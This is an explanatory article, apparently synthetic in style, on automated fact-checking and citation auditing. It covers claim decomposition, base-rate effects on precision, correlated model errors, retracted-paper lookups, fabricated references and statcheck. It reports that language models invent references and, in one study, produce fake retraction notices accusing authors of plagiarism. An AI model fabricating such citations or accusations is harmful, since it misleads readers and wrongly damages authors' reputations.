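# Automated verification of claims in the scientific and public record

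## How a machine checks a claim, and how its mistakes are counted

Automated verification is the use of software to check published statements and report those that look wrong. The statements may come from a scientific paper, an encyclopedia, a news story or a social media post. The software, called a *checker*, may be a short program that looks up each cited paper in a list of retracted papers, which are papers that journals have formally withdrawn. It may also be a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that reads a whole document and assesses it. A *flag* is a checker's unconfirmed report that something may be wrong.

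For years researchers mostly ran checkers on test collections, but in August, Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reported that AI agents were finding faults in decades-old papers and in reference databases.

### The proposal and the dispute

One reason to check claims by machine is that producing a claim can take less time and effort than checking it. A language model can write a plausible hypothesis, citation or news item in seconds, but checking it may take a person an afternoon or require a laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how AI agents make scientific ideas abundant and easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. *To Err Is Human* (2025) points out that peer reviewers are overloaded. Because new results build directly on old ones, a whole line of research can come to rest on an error they miss.

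Supporters argue that if machines can produce claims at this rate, machines should check them at the same rate. An early version of the idea appears in Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' *Truthful AI* (2021). *Truthful AI* is mainly about how to keep AI systems from stating falsehoods, but it also suggests that a platform, or a reader's own AI assistant, could use such a system, once built, to flag or hide posts it judged false. The paper also proposes that AI systems could witness data collection, and that a journal could require their testimony before publishing a study.

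Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes context notes on any web page, highlighting of misleading rhetoric, track records for public figures, tests of how honest AI systems are, and a way to trace any claim back to its evidence. The two proposals share an author, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped announce the sketches in *Some tools for collective epistemics* (2026). Forethought roughly guesses that a note on a short post would cost between one and ten cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Marking up everything one person reads would cost at least a dollar per hour of reading, and perhaps hundreds. Forethought's larger hope is that if lying reliably makes the liar look bad, fewer people will lie, and a society could settle into what it calls a "high-honesty equilibrium".

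Critics' main objection is that a fallible checker used everywhere spreads its errors everywhere. Human fact-checkers make different mistakes and can correct one another, but if they all consult the same model, they all make the same mistakes. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized this worry in 2021 as "algorithmic monoculture", and Bommasani and colleagues extended it in 2022 to the base models that many products share.

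Others worry about who would run the checker. Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, warns against rules that treat AI as a superior intermediary for scientific knowledge, and prefers many human intermediaries who contest each other's accounts. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, writes that authoritarian states already co-opt fact-checking and that national AI models could leave countries without a shared baseline of fact. Kaurov and Oreskes (2025), in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, expect an audit of the entire scholarly record and want scientists to lead it, but add that a corporation that wants to discredit science could also run one.

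Supporters accept much of this. Evans and colleagues wrote that any mechanism for deciding what is true will make errors, that political interests could capture it, and that early bad judgements could set lasting precedents. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a related danger, "trust lock-in", in which a misinformation tracker that wins wide trust without deserving it could be very hard to dislodge. Both camps expect checkers to err, but they disagree about how often and about whether anyone will still be able to notice.

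Human fact-checkers are adopting AI tools, partly because their funding has shrunk. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) summarises interviews that Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts held with 29 fact-checkers. They valued the tools' speed and scale but worried about their biases and poor handling of context.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Most checkers that work on free text descend from FEVER, a 2018 research competition. It fixed a two-stage procedure, which Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, describe as the dominant one: one module retrieves evidence, and another decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to judge. Many later systems first split the text into single claims. Here is an invented sentence from a review article, with a citation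 to a trial report at its end:

> In a 2019 trial of 400 nurses, a daily zinc tablet halved the number of colds, and hospitals in Norway and Sweden now supply it to staff.

**Splitting.** The sentence makes at least five claims: the trial took place in 2019, it had 400 participants, the tablet halved their colds, hospitals in Norway supply the tablet, and hospitals in Sweden do. A model that judges all five at once can miss a contradicted claim, because strong evidence for two parts out of three can outweigh the evidence against the third (*CREDENCE*, 2026). An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same pattern, with the checker passing compound claims on partial evidence.

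Splitting introduces its own errors, mostly by removing context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulation. A splitter that drops the context extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". The checker then finds evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or health care and labels the claim false, though this evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. In another of their examples, the checker correctly labels a statement about Miller, the "architect" of an immigration policy, as supported, but relies on a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

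Their own tool, Claimify, therefore works in stages. It discards whatever nobody could verify, looks for ambiguous wording, and drops the sentence if the context does not settle the meaning. It then splits what remains into separate claims, adding missing context in square brackets so that readers can see what the tool inferred. In the zinc sentence, "it" would have to become "a daily zinc tablet", or the search for Norwegian hospitals would find nothing useful. Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could continue until reaching "California exists", and that in earlier studies finer splitting did not consistently improve the verdicts.

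**Retrieval.** The checker next searches for evidence on each claim, in a fixed collection or on the open web. Checkers lose much of their accuracy at this step. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the evidence systems had found with evidence chosen by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. On a set of climate claims from social media, models given only the claim beat systems that also read retrieved documents. Poor documents misled those systems, and the models could probably guess some answers from the wording of the claims. Success in one field also did not carry over to another. The best system on biomedical claims scored 0.70 out of 1 on them and about 0.31 on the climate set.

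When a checker judges a claim, the third label, "not enough information", separates claims that the evidence doesn't settle from claims that it contradicts. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked 20,092 individual claims from them. They searched for evidence using only the name of each article's subject, so that the article's text could not bias the search towards confirming it. In a random sample from one model, GPT-5-mini, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and was insufficient to judge 30.5%. A checker that treated missing evidence as proof of falsehood would have marked almost a third of the claims as false.

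The share of claims left undecided also depends on which sources the checker searches. For an article on a computational linguistics conference, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six undecided. A curated set of websites then supported five of those six.

**Reporting.** Finally, the checker combines its separate verdicts into a report. *CREDENCE* gives the whole sentence the label that most of its parts received. This simple rule can bring back the problem that splitting was meant to solve, because a sentence with two true parts and one false part still passes. A stricter rule would flag the sentence if any part fails, but it would raise more false alarms in long sentences.

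Some checkers assign a confidence score to each part of a claim. The one in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) computes the probability that the evidence it already has supports each part, and searches the web only when that probability falls in a middle band, where the verdict is uncertain. With a band from 0.3 to 0.7, scores of 0.97 for "400 nurses" and 0.08 for "halved" would not trigger a search, but a score of 0.55 for the Norwegian hospitals would.

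Fuller systems add steps at the beginning and end. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry to a research competition that starts with picking out claims worth checking and looking for earlier fact-checks of them, and ends with a written explanation. In this entry, the model first receives a human fact-checker's verdict and then writes an article explaining it, so a fluent explanation is not independent evidence that the verdict is right.

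### Four things to compare a claim with

The same procedure can answer quite different questions, depending on what the checker holds the claim against.

The closest source a checker can compare a claim with is the rest of the same document. Suppose a table later in the review lists 120 colds among the 200 nurses without zinc and 84 among the 200 who took it. That is 30% fewer, so the table and the word "halved" cannot both be right. A checker can find this conflict without outside evidence, but it cannot tell from the conflict alone which of the two is wrong. It will also miss an invented study whose numbers agree with each other.

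A *source check* compares the sentence with the source it cites. If the trial report also gives 30%, the review misreported it. If the report gives 50%, the sentence passes, though the trial may still have been badly run. Kaurov and Oreskes describe how employees of Monsanto, the manufacturer of the herbicide glyphosate, ghostwrote a widely cited review of its safety. The glyphosate review continued to influence citations, policy documents and Wikipedia pages even after the ghostwriting was exposed. Any sentence that reported the glyphosate review accurately would pass a source check.

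Checking a claim against the world at large means, in practice, checking it against whatever else people have written, such as other zinc trials, hospital websites and news reports. This can show that a claim conflicts with the rest of the record. It works poorly when little has been written or when many sources copied the same one, and a real discovery will often have nothing to match it. A verdict can also go out of date. Swedish hospitals may stop handing out tablets next year, and Saeed and Razniewski warn that "supported" does not mean permanently true.

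The most demanding check compares the claim with the result of doing the work again. For the zinc trial, this could mean recalculating the percentage, re-running the analysis on the original data, or giving tablets to another 400 nurses for a winter. Recalculation shows whether the result follows from the data, but not whether the data are genuine. A new trial tests the effect itself, though one failed repeat may be due to chance or different conditions.

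A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and the result is unambiguous. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one the paper announces. Most of science has no equivalent. In a case Google DeepMind describes, reading was not enough to tell which existing drugs would help against liver scarring. Gary Peltz at Stanford picked two candidates, drawing on the literature and decades of expertise, and an AI agent picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, and two of the agent's did.

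An accuracy figure for a checker means little unless the reader knows what the checker was judging. A tool that is right 95% of the time about whether a source supports a sentence may be right far less often about whether the sentence is true.

### Counting the mistakes

A checker can miss a real error, or it can flag a correct claim, which is called a *false positive*. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the checker flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are real errors. Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is the share of all the claims that are wrong, whatever checker is used.

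Take 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% are false. A checker catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 18,000 out of 67,000, or 27%. Nearly three flags in four are mistaken, although the checker sounds good on paper, because true claims outnumber false ones by 49 to 1 and a small slice of a huge group is still large. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and a share *f* of true claims wrongly flagged:

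precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The formula shows that reducing wrong flags can raise precision far more than improving recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 29%. Wrongly flagging 0.5% of true claims instead of 5% would leave 4,900 wrong flags and raise precision to 79%. Precision also depends on the share of claims that are false, so a checker that scores well on a test collection may do worse outside it. The original checker would have a precision of 82% if 20% of the claims were false, but only 18% if 1.2% were, which is the share that the evidence contradicted in the GPT-5-mini sample.

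Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the problem. This checker judges 94.9% of the claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would judge 98% correctly.

The effect of false positives on the record depends on *human review*, in which a person decides on each flag before anyone publishes it or acts on it. If an editor skipped review and marked every flagged claim as false, the number of wrong entries in the record would rise from 20,000 to 51,000, made up of the 2,000 missed errors and the 49,000 true claims now marked false. With the better checker, it would fall to 6,900. The number would stay the same at a precision of 50%, which here means wrongly flagging about 1.8% of true claims. This count treats both kinds of wrong entry as equally bad, though an author falsely accused of an error might consider that worse than a missed error.

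Reviewing flags also takes time. At ten minutes each, 67,000 flags would occupy one full-time reviewer for about six years. Science's *AI in scientific publishing* reports a similar problem already affecting publishers, where rigorous human checking of AI-generated papers is creating bottlenecks.

*Calibration* is how well a checker's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 verdicts given at 90% confidence, about 900 should be correct. Reviewers with a calibrated checker can start with its surest flags and stop when they find too few errors to justify the effort. But a checker that gave every claim in the example a 2% chance of being false would also be perfectly calibrated, and it wouldn't help reviewers find the false ones. Evans and colleagues describe a system that assigns 90% confidence to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. It is calibrated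 on average but badly misleads people about the false statement. Google DeepMind regards calibrated confidence in open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem.

Recall is the hardest of these to measure in practice. Reviewers can check a list of flags and count the correct ones, but they can't count the missed errors unless someone already knows where the errors are.

One way to raise precision is to keep only the flags that a second checker agrees with. If the second checker is as good as the first and its mistakes are independent, 16,200 correct flags and 2,450 false ones remain, a precision of 87%. If it instead repeats half of the first checker's false flags, 24,500 false flags remain and precision is 40%. The monoculture argument depends on which of these cases is closer to how real checkers behave.

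*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

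Some of this agreement may arise without any dependence between the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that two independent models can succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones, so the measured excess agreement depends on the choice of baseline. This objection applies less to Kim and colleagues' result, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the wrong answers matched. Still, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust a second opinion, because comparing two checkers won't reveal a false flag that both raise.

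## Checking reference lists for retracted and nonexistent papers

The simplest checkers test whether each paper in a reference list exists and whether a journal has retracted it, without judging the citing paper's argument. Public databases list both published papers and retractions, so automated checking should work better here than almost anywhere else. Yet researchers still cite retracted papers, and invented references have become much more common in published work since 2024.

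### How retracted papers stay in use

In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) traced citations to 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. In the full text of open-access articles, they found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after the year of its retraction. Only 722 passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. They searched broadly for acknowledgments, checking for words such as "retract" and "withdraw" in the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side, and for citations to the retraction notice. They read every hit. If an article mentioned a paper's retraction once, they counted all the article's passages about that paper as acknowledging it.

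Citations of notorious retracted papers are more likely to mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider list an earlier study of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which found that 72% of citations from 2011 to 2018 mentioned the retraction. By contrast, *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) describes a fraudulent clinical trial report whose retraction went unmentioned in 96% of the later citations that researchers examined. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (Sharma and Khurana, 2025) reports that authors were still citing this trial eleven years later in support of a nutritional treatment.

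*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) reports a more recent figure, based on a random sample of 400 papers from 52,975 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, held 397 of them, and 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations.

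Gracia also tried to find out how the citing papers used the retracted results, but this part of the study failed its quality control. The AI model doing the reading could confirm only 24 of 32 sampled citations, below the preset minimum of 28, mainly because publishers' websites blocked it. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted results, but these are examples, not a measured rate. Gracia reports this failure and those of five other controls: three on European law, one on matching retracted papers by title, and one on counting citations inside a training dataset that turned out to contain almost no reference lists. The 53% comes from OpenAlex's citation links and doesn't depend on the failed check, although 2 of the 32 sampled links were wrong.

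The evidence conflicts on whether retraction reduces citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 preprint on 172 papers about clinical trials by one nutrition researcher, in which citations to the retracted and the unmarked papers followed similar curves. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations before retraction and 0.47 times as many two years after it. This larger and more varied sample deserves more weight, so retraction probably cuts citations by more than half, though retracted papers still get cited.

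Sharma and Khurana mention a study in anaesthesiology in which 89% of authors were unaware that they had cited a retracted article, perhaps because they worked from saved copies. Yet OpenAlex had marked 392 of Gracia's 397 papers as retracted, so the information needed to warn these authors was already public and readable by software.

### Looking up a reference

Most lookup tools depend on the Retraction Watch database, which grew out of a journalism blog. Ivan Oransky and Adam Marcus founded the blog in 2010 and opened the database in 2018. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly publications, acquired the database in 2023. Information Today Europe's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community* reported about 43,000 retractions in the database and 14,000 in Crossref's own records. Since January 2025, any program can query the combined data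 through Crossref's public interface. By October 2026, the database covered 62,735 retracted papers.

A checker can look up retracted papers in a reference list without a language model. It splits the list into entries, extracts each entry's DOI (a permanent identifier), and searches for it among the DOIs of retracted papers. If an entry has no DOI, the checker compares the title and year instead, allowing for small differences in spelling. It flags any match, and the flag can include the date of the retraction and the journal's reasons.

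The reference manager Zotero warns users about retracted papers, so authors can catch them while writing. Some publishers also check reference lists when a manuscript arrives. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a tool at the publisher Frontiers that flags references to retracted, irrelevant or invented work. It flags about 5% of manuscripts, and some of the flags are wrong. The "Feet of Clay" detector, part of computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener, finds published articles that cite retracted work. Cabanac has posted comments on more than 1,700 of these articles to prompt readers to reassess them.

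Matching by DOI is very accurate where it is possible. Mohasel Arjomandi checked 300 papers matched this way and found no wrong matches among the 292 that had a title to compare. Title matching is a little worse, with 145 of 150 matches correct in Gracia's sample. Misses are more common than false matches. Mohasel Arjomandi found only 83% of the retracted papers in a large open database of citations. The Retraction Watch list was missing 3,205 papers that PubMed marked as retracted, most of them with recent notices.

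A retraction label can also get lost or distorted when one database copies from another. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) found that OpenAlex had reduced Crossref's detailed record of each paper's status to a single yes-or-no field, which led to misclassified papers. A reader commenting at Retraction Watch reported a similar problem after bulk exporting the records of 47 retracted papers from the database Web of Science. According to the reader, the word "retracted" appeared only in the article-type field, and the reference manager EndNote gave no alert.

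A reference check done when an author submits a manuscript also misses cited papers that are retracted later, so someone has to repeat the check after the manuscript is published. Just over half of the retractions that Hsiao and Schneider studied came within two years of publication, but in 2020 a journal retracted a paper that was 45 years old.

Even a correct match doesn't show that the author did anything wrong. Hsiao and Schneider sorted the 722 passages that acknowledged a retraction by purpose. Most often, authors cited the retracted paper to describe related work or to give an example of bad science. Others cited it to explain why a review had left it out, to report an attempt to reproduce the result, or to study misconduct. A lookup can't distinguish these uses from reliance on a withdrawn result, so a person has to read the sentence. But about 95% of the passages in their study didn't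 mention the retraction, so most flags on late citations would give the author at least the word "retracted" to add.

### Asking a model to remember

A chatbot could try to identify retracted papers from what it learned in training, without checking a database. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this on three models running offline: OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. The test favoured the models because the 161 retracted papers had attracted a lot of attention online and were retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Given each paper's title and abstract, GPT OSS described 29 as retracted, Gemma 25 and DeepSeek 19, so the models missed between 82% and 88% of the retractions. Their answers often said that the abstract contained no sign of a retraction, which suggests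 that they were based only on the text provided.

Checking with a second model would have added little. All three models missed the same 125 papers, compared with about 98 expected if each model had missed papers independently at its observed rate.

For comparison, Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 articles from eight journals, almost none of them retracted. With the full text, the models made 55 false claims of retraction and 48,977 correct denials. Another 46,968 answers were missing or in a form Thelwall could not score, so the low error rate covers only about half the answers. Some false claims came with an entire invented retraction notice. One such notice, for an article in a mathematics journal, included a charge of plagiarism, a list of overlapping papers and an editor-in-chief's signature.

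False claims were rarer still when the models saw only titles and abstracts, at 28 among 48,831 usable answers. Even this rate would be a problem because retractions are rare. Suppose journals have retracted one paper in every 1,000. Among a million papers, models with these error rates would correctly flag about 150 of the 1,000 retracted ones and wrongly flag about 570 sound ones, so roughly four in five flags would be false.

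The false claims don't seem to reflect real flaws in the articles either. Thelwall asked Gemma whether the articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, and it answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal. A spot check of 30 articles turned up two plausible complaints, both too complex to settle. These results apply to models working offline. A model with web access can look up the retraction notice in the database.

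### When the evidence lacks the correction

A checker that retrieves evidence can still go wrong if its collection contains a retracted paper without its retraction notice. Suppose a journal retracts the zinc trial from the earlier example because someone made up the data. A checker that finds an old copy of the paper will label the claim "supported". It may also find reviews that repeated the result before the retraction and count them as further support.

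Gracia measured how common such copies are in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers that developers use to train language models. Of 38,422 retracted papers, about 12,229 were in it. Gracia checked 145 of these and found no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection for 115 (79%). The title-matching control failed here, with 25 of 30 matches correct, so Gracia kept the matching rule, measured its accuracy on 150 new cases and adjusted the estimate. Some of these papers may report sound results, since the retraction notices mention plagiarism for 11% of them and duplicate publication for 10%, but a checker can't identify those papers without the notices.

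Gracia used official corrections of European Union laws to test how models handle superseded text. One legal training dataset still held the uncorrected wording for 1,989 of the 2,082 corrections that Gracia could test. Five models answered 59 questions about corrected passages without being given any documents. When they committed to one version, they gave the erroneous one 45% of the time, and only one of the 295 answers stated that the model didn't know. Shown both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one in 53% of cases, barely better than chance. When each passage had its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

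This doesn't prove that the dataset caused the wrong answers. Gracia also compared a model trained on legal text with the model it was built from, and the legal model did not prefer the errors more often. The labelled test was also easy, because the label nearly revealed the answer. Even so, the result suggests an easy fix, which is to store each paper's retraction status with its text and pass both to the checker.

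### References to papers that nobody wrote

Language models also produce references to papers that don't exist, often by recombining parts of real ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) gives the example of Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper that a later survey cited with the correct identifier but with invented authors and extra words in the title. A lookup by identifier would have confirmed this reference, and a lookup by title might have treated the extra words as a minor error.

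*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate of how many invented references have reached the literature. Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and the social science server SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review). Some real references never match anything, because the source is obscure or the software misread the title, so they took the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Projected over the whole year, that makes 146,932 invented references, mostly one or two per paper in otherwise ordinary papers.

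Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a different kind of audit, published in *The Lancet*, which identified 4,046 individual fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Badalova and Mayr (2026) summarise its results in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*: one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Naddaf and Quill, working with the company Grounded AI, screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, cleared 22 and could not decide on 13. If the same share of all scholarly output were affected, 65 in just over 4,000, the total for the year would be more than 110,000 publications.

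These estimates differ widely. For 2025, Topaz's group found fabricated references in about 0.2% of papers, and Naddaf and Quill found them in about 1.6%. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference has risen by 2 percentage points or more in every collection they studied. Topaz's figure is probably too low, because the Lancet audit covered only references with an identifier, leaving out more than 28 million. An article in Practical Neurology also noted that the audit's validation estimated precision but not recall. Zhao's excess method could overestimate the rise if authors now cite more blog posts and software pages that the filters fail to recognise.

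All of them report that the problem is growing, as do smaller studies. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them presented at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

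Errors in the checking program can inflate such numbers, as happened in İlter's own paper. Its first version, in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew the figure in November after a reader's question, and none of the 939 flagged citations turned out to be fabricated. The original program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces joined many DOIs to the words that followed. When it looked up these joined strings and found nothing, it recorded a "confirmed hallucination". It also mistook pieces of tables for references and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

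When İlter repeated the audit from the authors' source files, 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. Even the improved program was poor at finding them. Only five of the 49 references it marked as candidates were fabricated, and it listed the other eight fabrications as partial matches. İlter found those eight by going through the doubtful entries with an AI assistant, and no second person checked the verdicts.

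Tools that anyone can download have similar trouble. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three documents by hand, found that 33 were invented or otherwise faulty, and then ran five of these tools on all 104.

| Tool | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
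| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The precision figures overstate how well the tools would do on typical papers, because almost a third of the test references were faulty. If only 0.4% were faulty, close to the arXiv estimate, fewer than one in a hundred of Hallucinator's flags would be right. In a paper with 50 references, it would flag about 20 good ones. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, because the test covered only three documents and its faulty references included real papers with wrong details. But an editor would still need to check flags like these before rejecting a manuscript.

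Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she uses plagiarism software to find odd references and then looks them up herself. In January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because they contained fake references. For ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and passed 9,000 on for manual checking. That number is manageable, but at ten minutes per citation, checking them all would still take one person 1,500 hours.

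Most invented references never undergo such a check. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. Of the invented references they followed from bioRxiv preprints to the published articles, 85.3% remained. Publishers rarely correct the papers afterwards. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the Lancet audit, reported that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers it identified.

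Uncorrected references can eventually make the lookup itself unreliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has seen only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. In their audit, they accepted a title as valid if several papers had cited it consistently, so an invented paper could pass if enough authors copied the reference.

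A reference can also be real, current and correctly formatted but fail to support the claim it is cited for. Researchers call this a quotation error. Zhao and colleagues consider these errors more common than invented references and much harder to detect, but they do not estimate how often they occur. To find them, a person or a language model has to check the cited source against the claim.

### Guilt by citation

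If fabricated or unsound papers tend to cite one another, a retracted reference might be a sign that the citing paper is unsound too. Sharma and Khurana looked at citations to papers retracted for plagiarism or for fake peer review. Only 1.6% of citations to the plagiarism group and 2.4% of citations to the fake peer review group came from papers that were also retracted, but about half of those retractions were for the same reason as the cited paper's. These figures are retrospective, and the way journals retract papers may explain part of the pattern. When a journal retracts a whole special issue, papers in it that cite each other are retracted together.

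Mohasel Arjomandi tested whether citing retracted work predicts a paper's own retraction. The study identified which of 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023 cited work already retracted by the end of January 2024, then counted retractions among the full set until October 2026. Of the papers with no retracted reference, 0.035% were later retracted. The rate was 0.27% for papers with one such reference and 0.83% for those with three or four. Among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were about three times as high for those that cited retracted work, so differences between journals alone don't explain the link.

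Counting retracted references is still a weak screen. Among the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, journals later retracted nine. Many of the others were review articles, which have long reference lists and are rarely retracted. Excluding reviews raised the number to 22, but Mohasel Arjomandi made this adjustment only after seeing the results. And 84% of the papers that journals later retracted had cited no retracted work.

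The best predictor also depended on the starting date. When Mohasel Arjomandi moved that date back to September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, a journal's own past retraction rate worked much better. Its top 1,000 included 68 future retractions, against 11 for retracted references. With a starting date of January 2024, after the wave had passed, its top 1,000 included one future retraction.

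Of the 218,561 papers that cited retracted work, journals retracted 683 (0.3%) in the period studied. The share of unsound papers could well be higher, since some that deserve retraction may never receive it. But a public list that presented all the citing papers as suspect would accuse many authors on very little evidence, including some who cited a paper years before its retraction and could not have known. A fairer flag would name the retracted reference, give the dates of the citation and the retraction, and let readers judge whether the argument depends on that reference. In 9 of the 24 citations that Gracia's reader could confirm, the citing paper did not rely on the retracted results.

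## Statcheck and other checks by fixed rules

Reference lookups need an outside database, but some errors show up in a paper's own numbers. Statcheck, a free program that Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote for psychology papers, looks for p-values that don't match the test results printed beside them. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05, so a small misprint near that threshold can make a nonsignificant result look significant.

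### Recomputing a p-value

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes how statcheck works. The program converts an article to plain text and searches for results written exactly in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), such as "t(28) = 1.80, p = .04". Here 1.80 is the test statistic, which compares the size of the effect with the noise in the data, and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. These two numbers determine the p-value, so statcheck recomputes it and compares it with the printed value. It labels a mismatch an inconsistency, or a gross inconsistency if the two values fall on different sides of .05.

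In this example, the recomputed p-value is about .083. Statcheck also allows for rounding, since a printed 1.80 could stand for anything from 1.795 to 1.805, which gives p-values from about .082 to .084. The printed .04 is well outside that range and on the other side of .05, so Statcheck reports a gross inconsistency.

However, .083 is the p-value of a two-sided test, which counts large effects in either direction. Researchers who predicted the direction in advance may run a one-sided test, which halves the p-value to about .041, and then the printed .04 is correct. Statcheck therefore searches the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional", and removes the flag if it finds any of these words and the result would be consistent as a one-sided test.

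Statcheck would still wrongly flag a one-sided test if the author wrote only "we predicted higher scores." It would also miss a real misprint if the word "directional" appeared in an unrelated paragraph. The program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, adds that when the effect runs opposite to the prediction, statcheck would wrongly flag the correct one-sided value, which would then be about .96.

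### Errors in half the papers

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It found readable results in 16,695 of them, with 258,105 p-values in total. Of these p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. The median article contained 11 p-values, so 49.6% of articles had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency. The rates had held steady or fallen since 1985.

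Most of the errors didn't affect any conclusion. P-values reported as significant were grossly inconsistent more often (1.56%) than those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). The cause could be deliberate rounding, less careful checking of welcome results, or journals' preference for significant findings. Some flagged p-values are correct, and the mistake is in the test statistic, for example when an author types 1.203 instead of 12.03.

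### Fifty thousand reports on PubPeer

Chris Hartgerink, a PhD student at Tilburg University and co-author of the prevalence study, then used statcheck on a larger collection of articles. *688,112 statistical results* describes a search of 167,318 articles, which found readable results in 50,845. According to Motherboard, the results were released on 23 August 2016 on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers. Every article with readable results was to get a public report, even if statcheck had found no errors, and its authors received an email.

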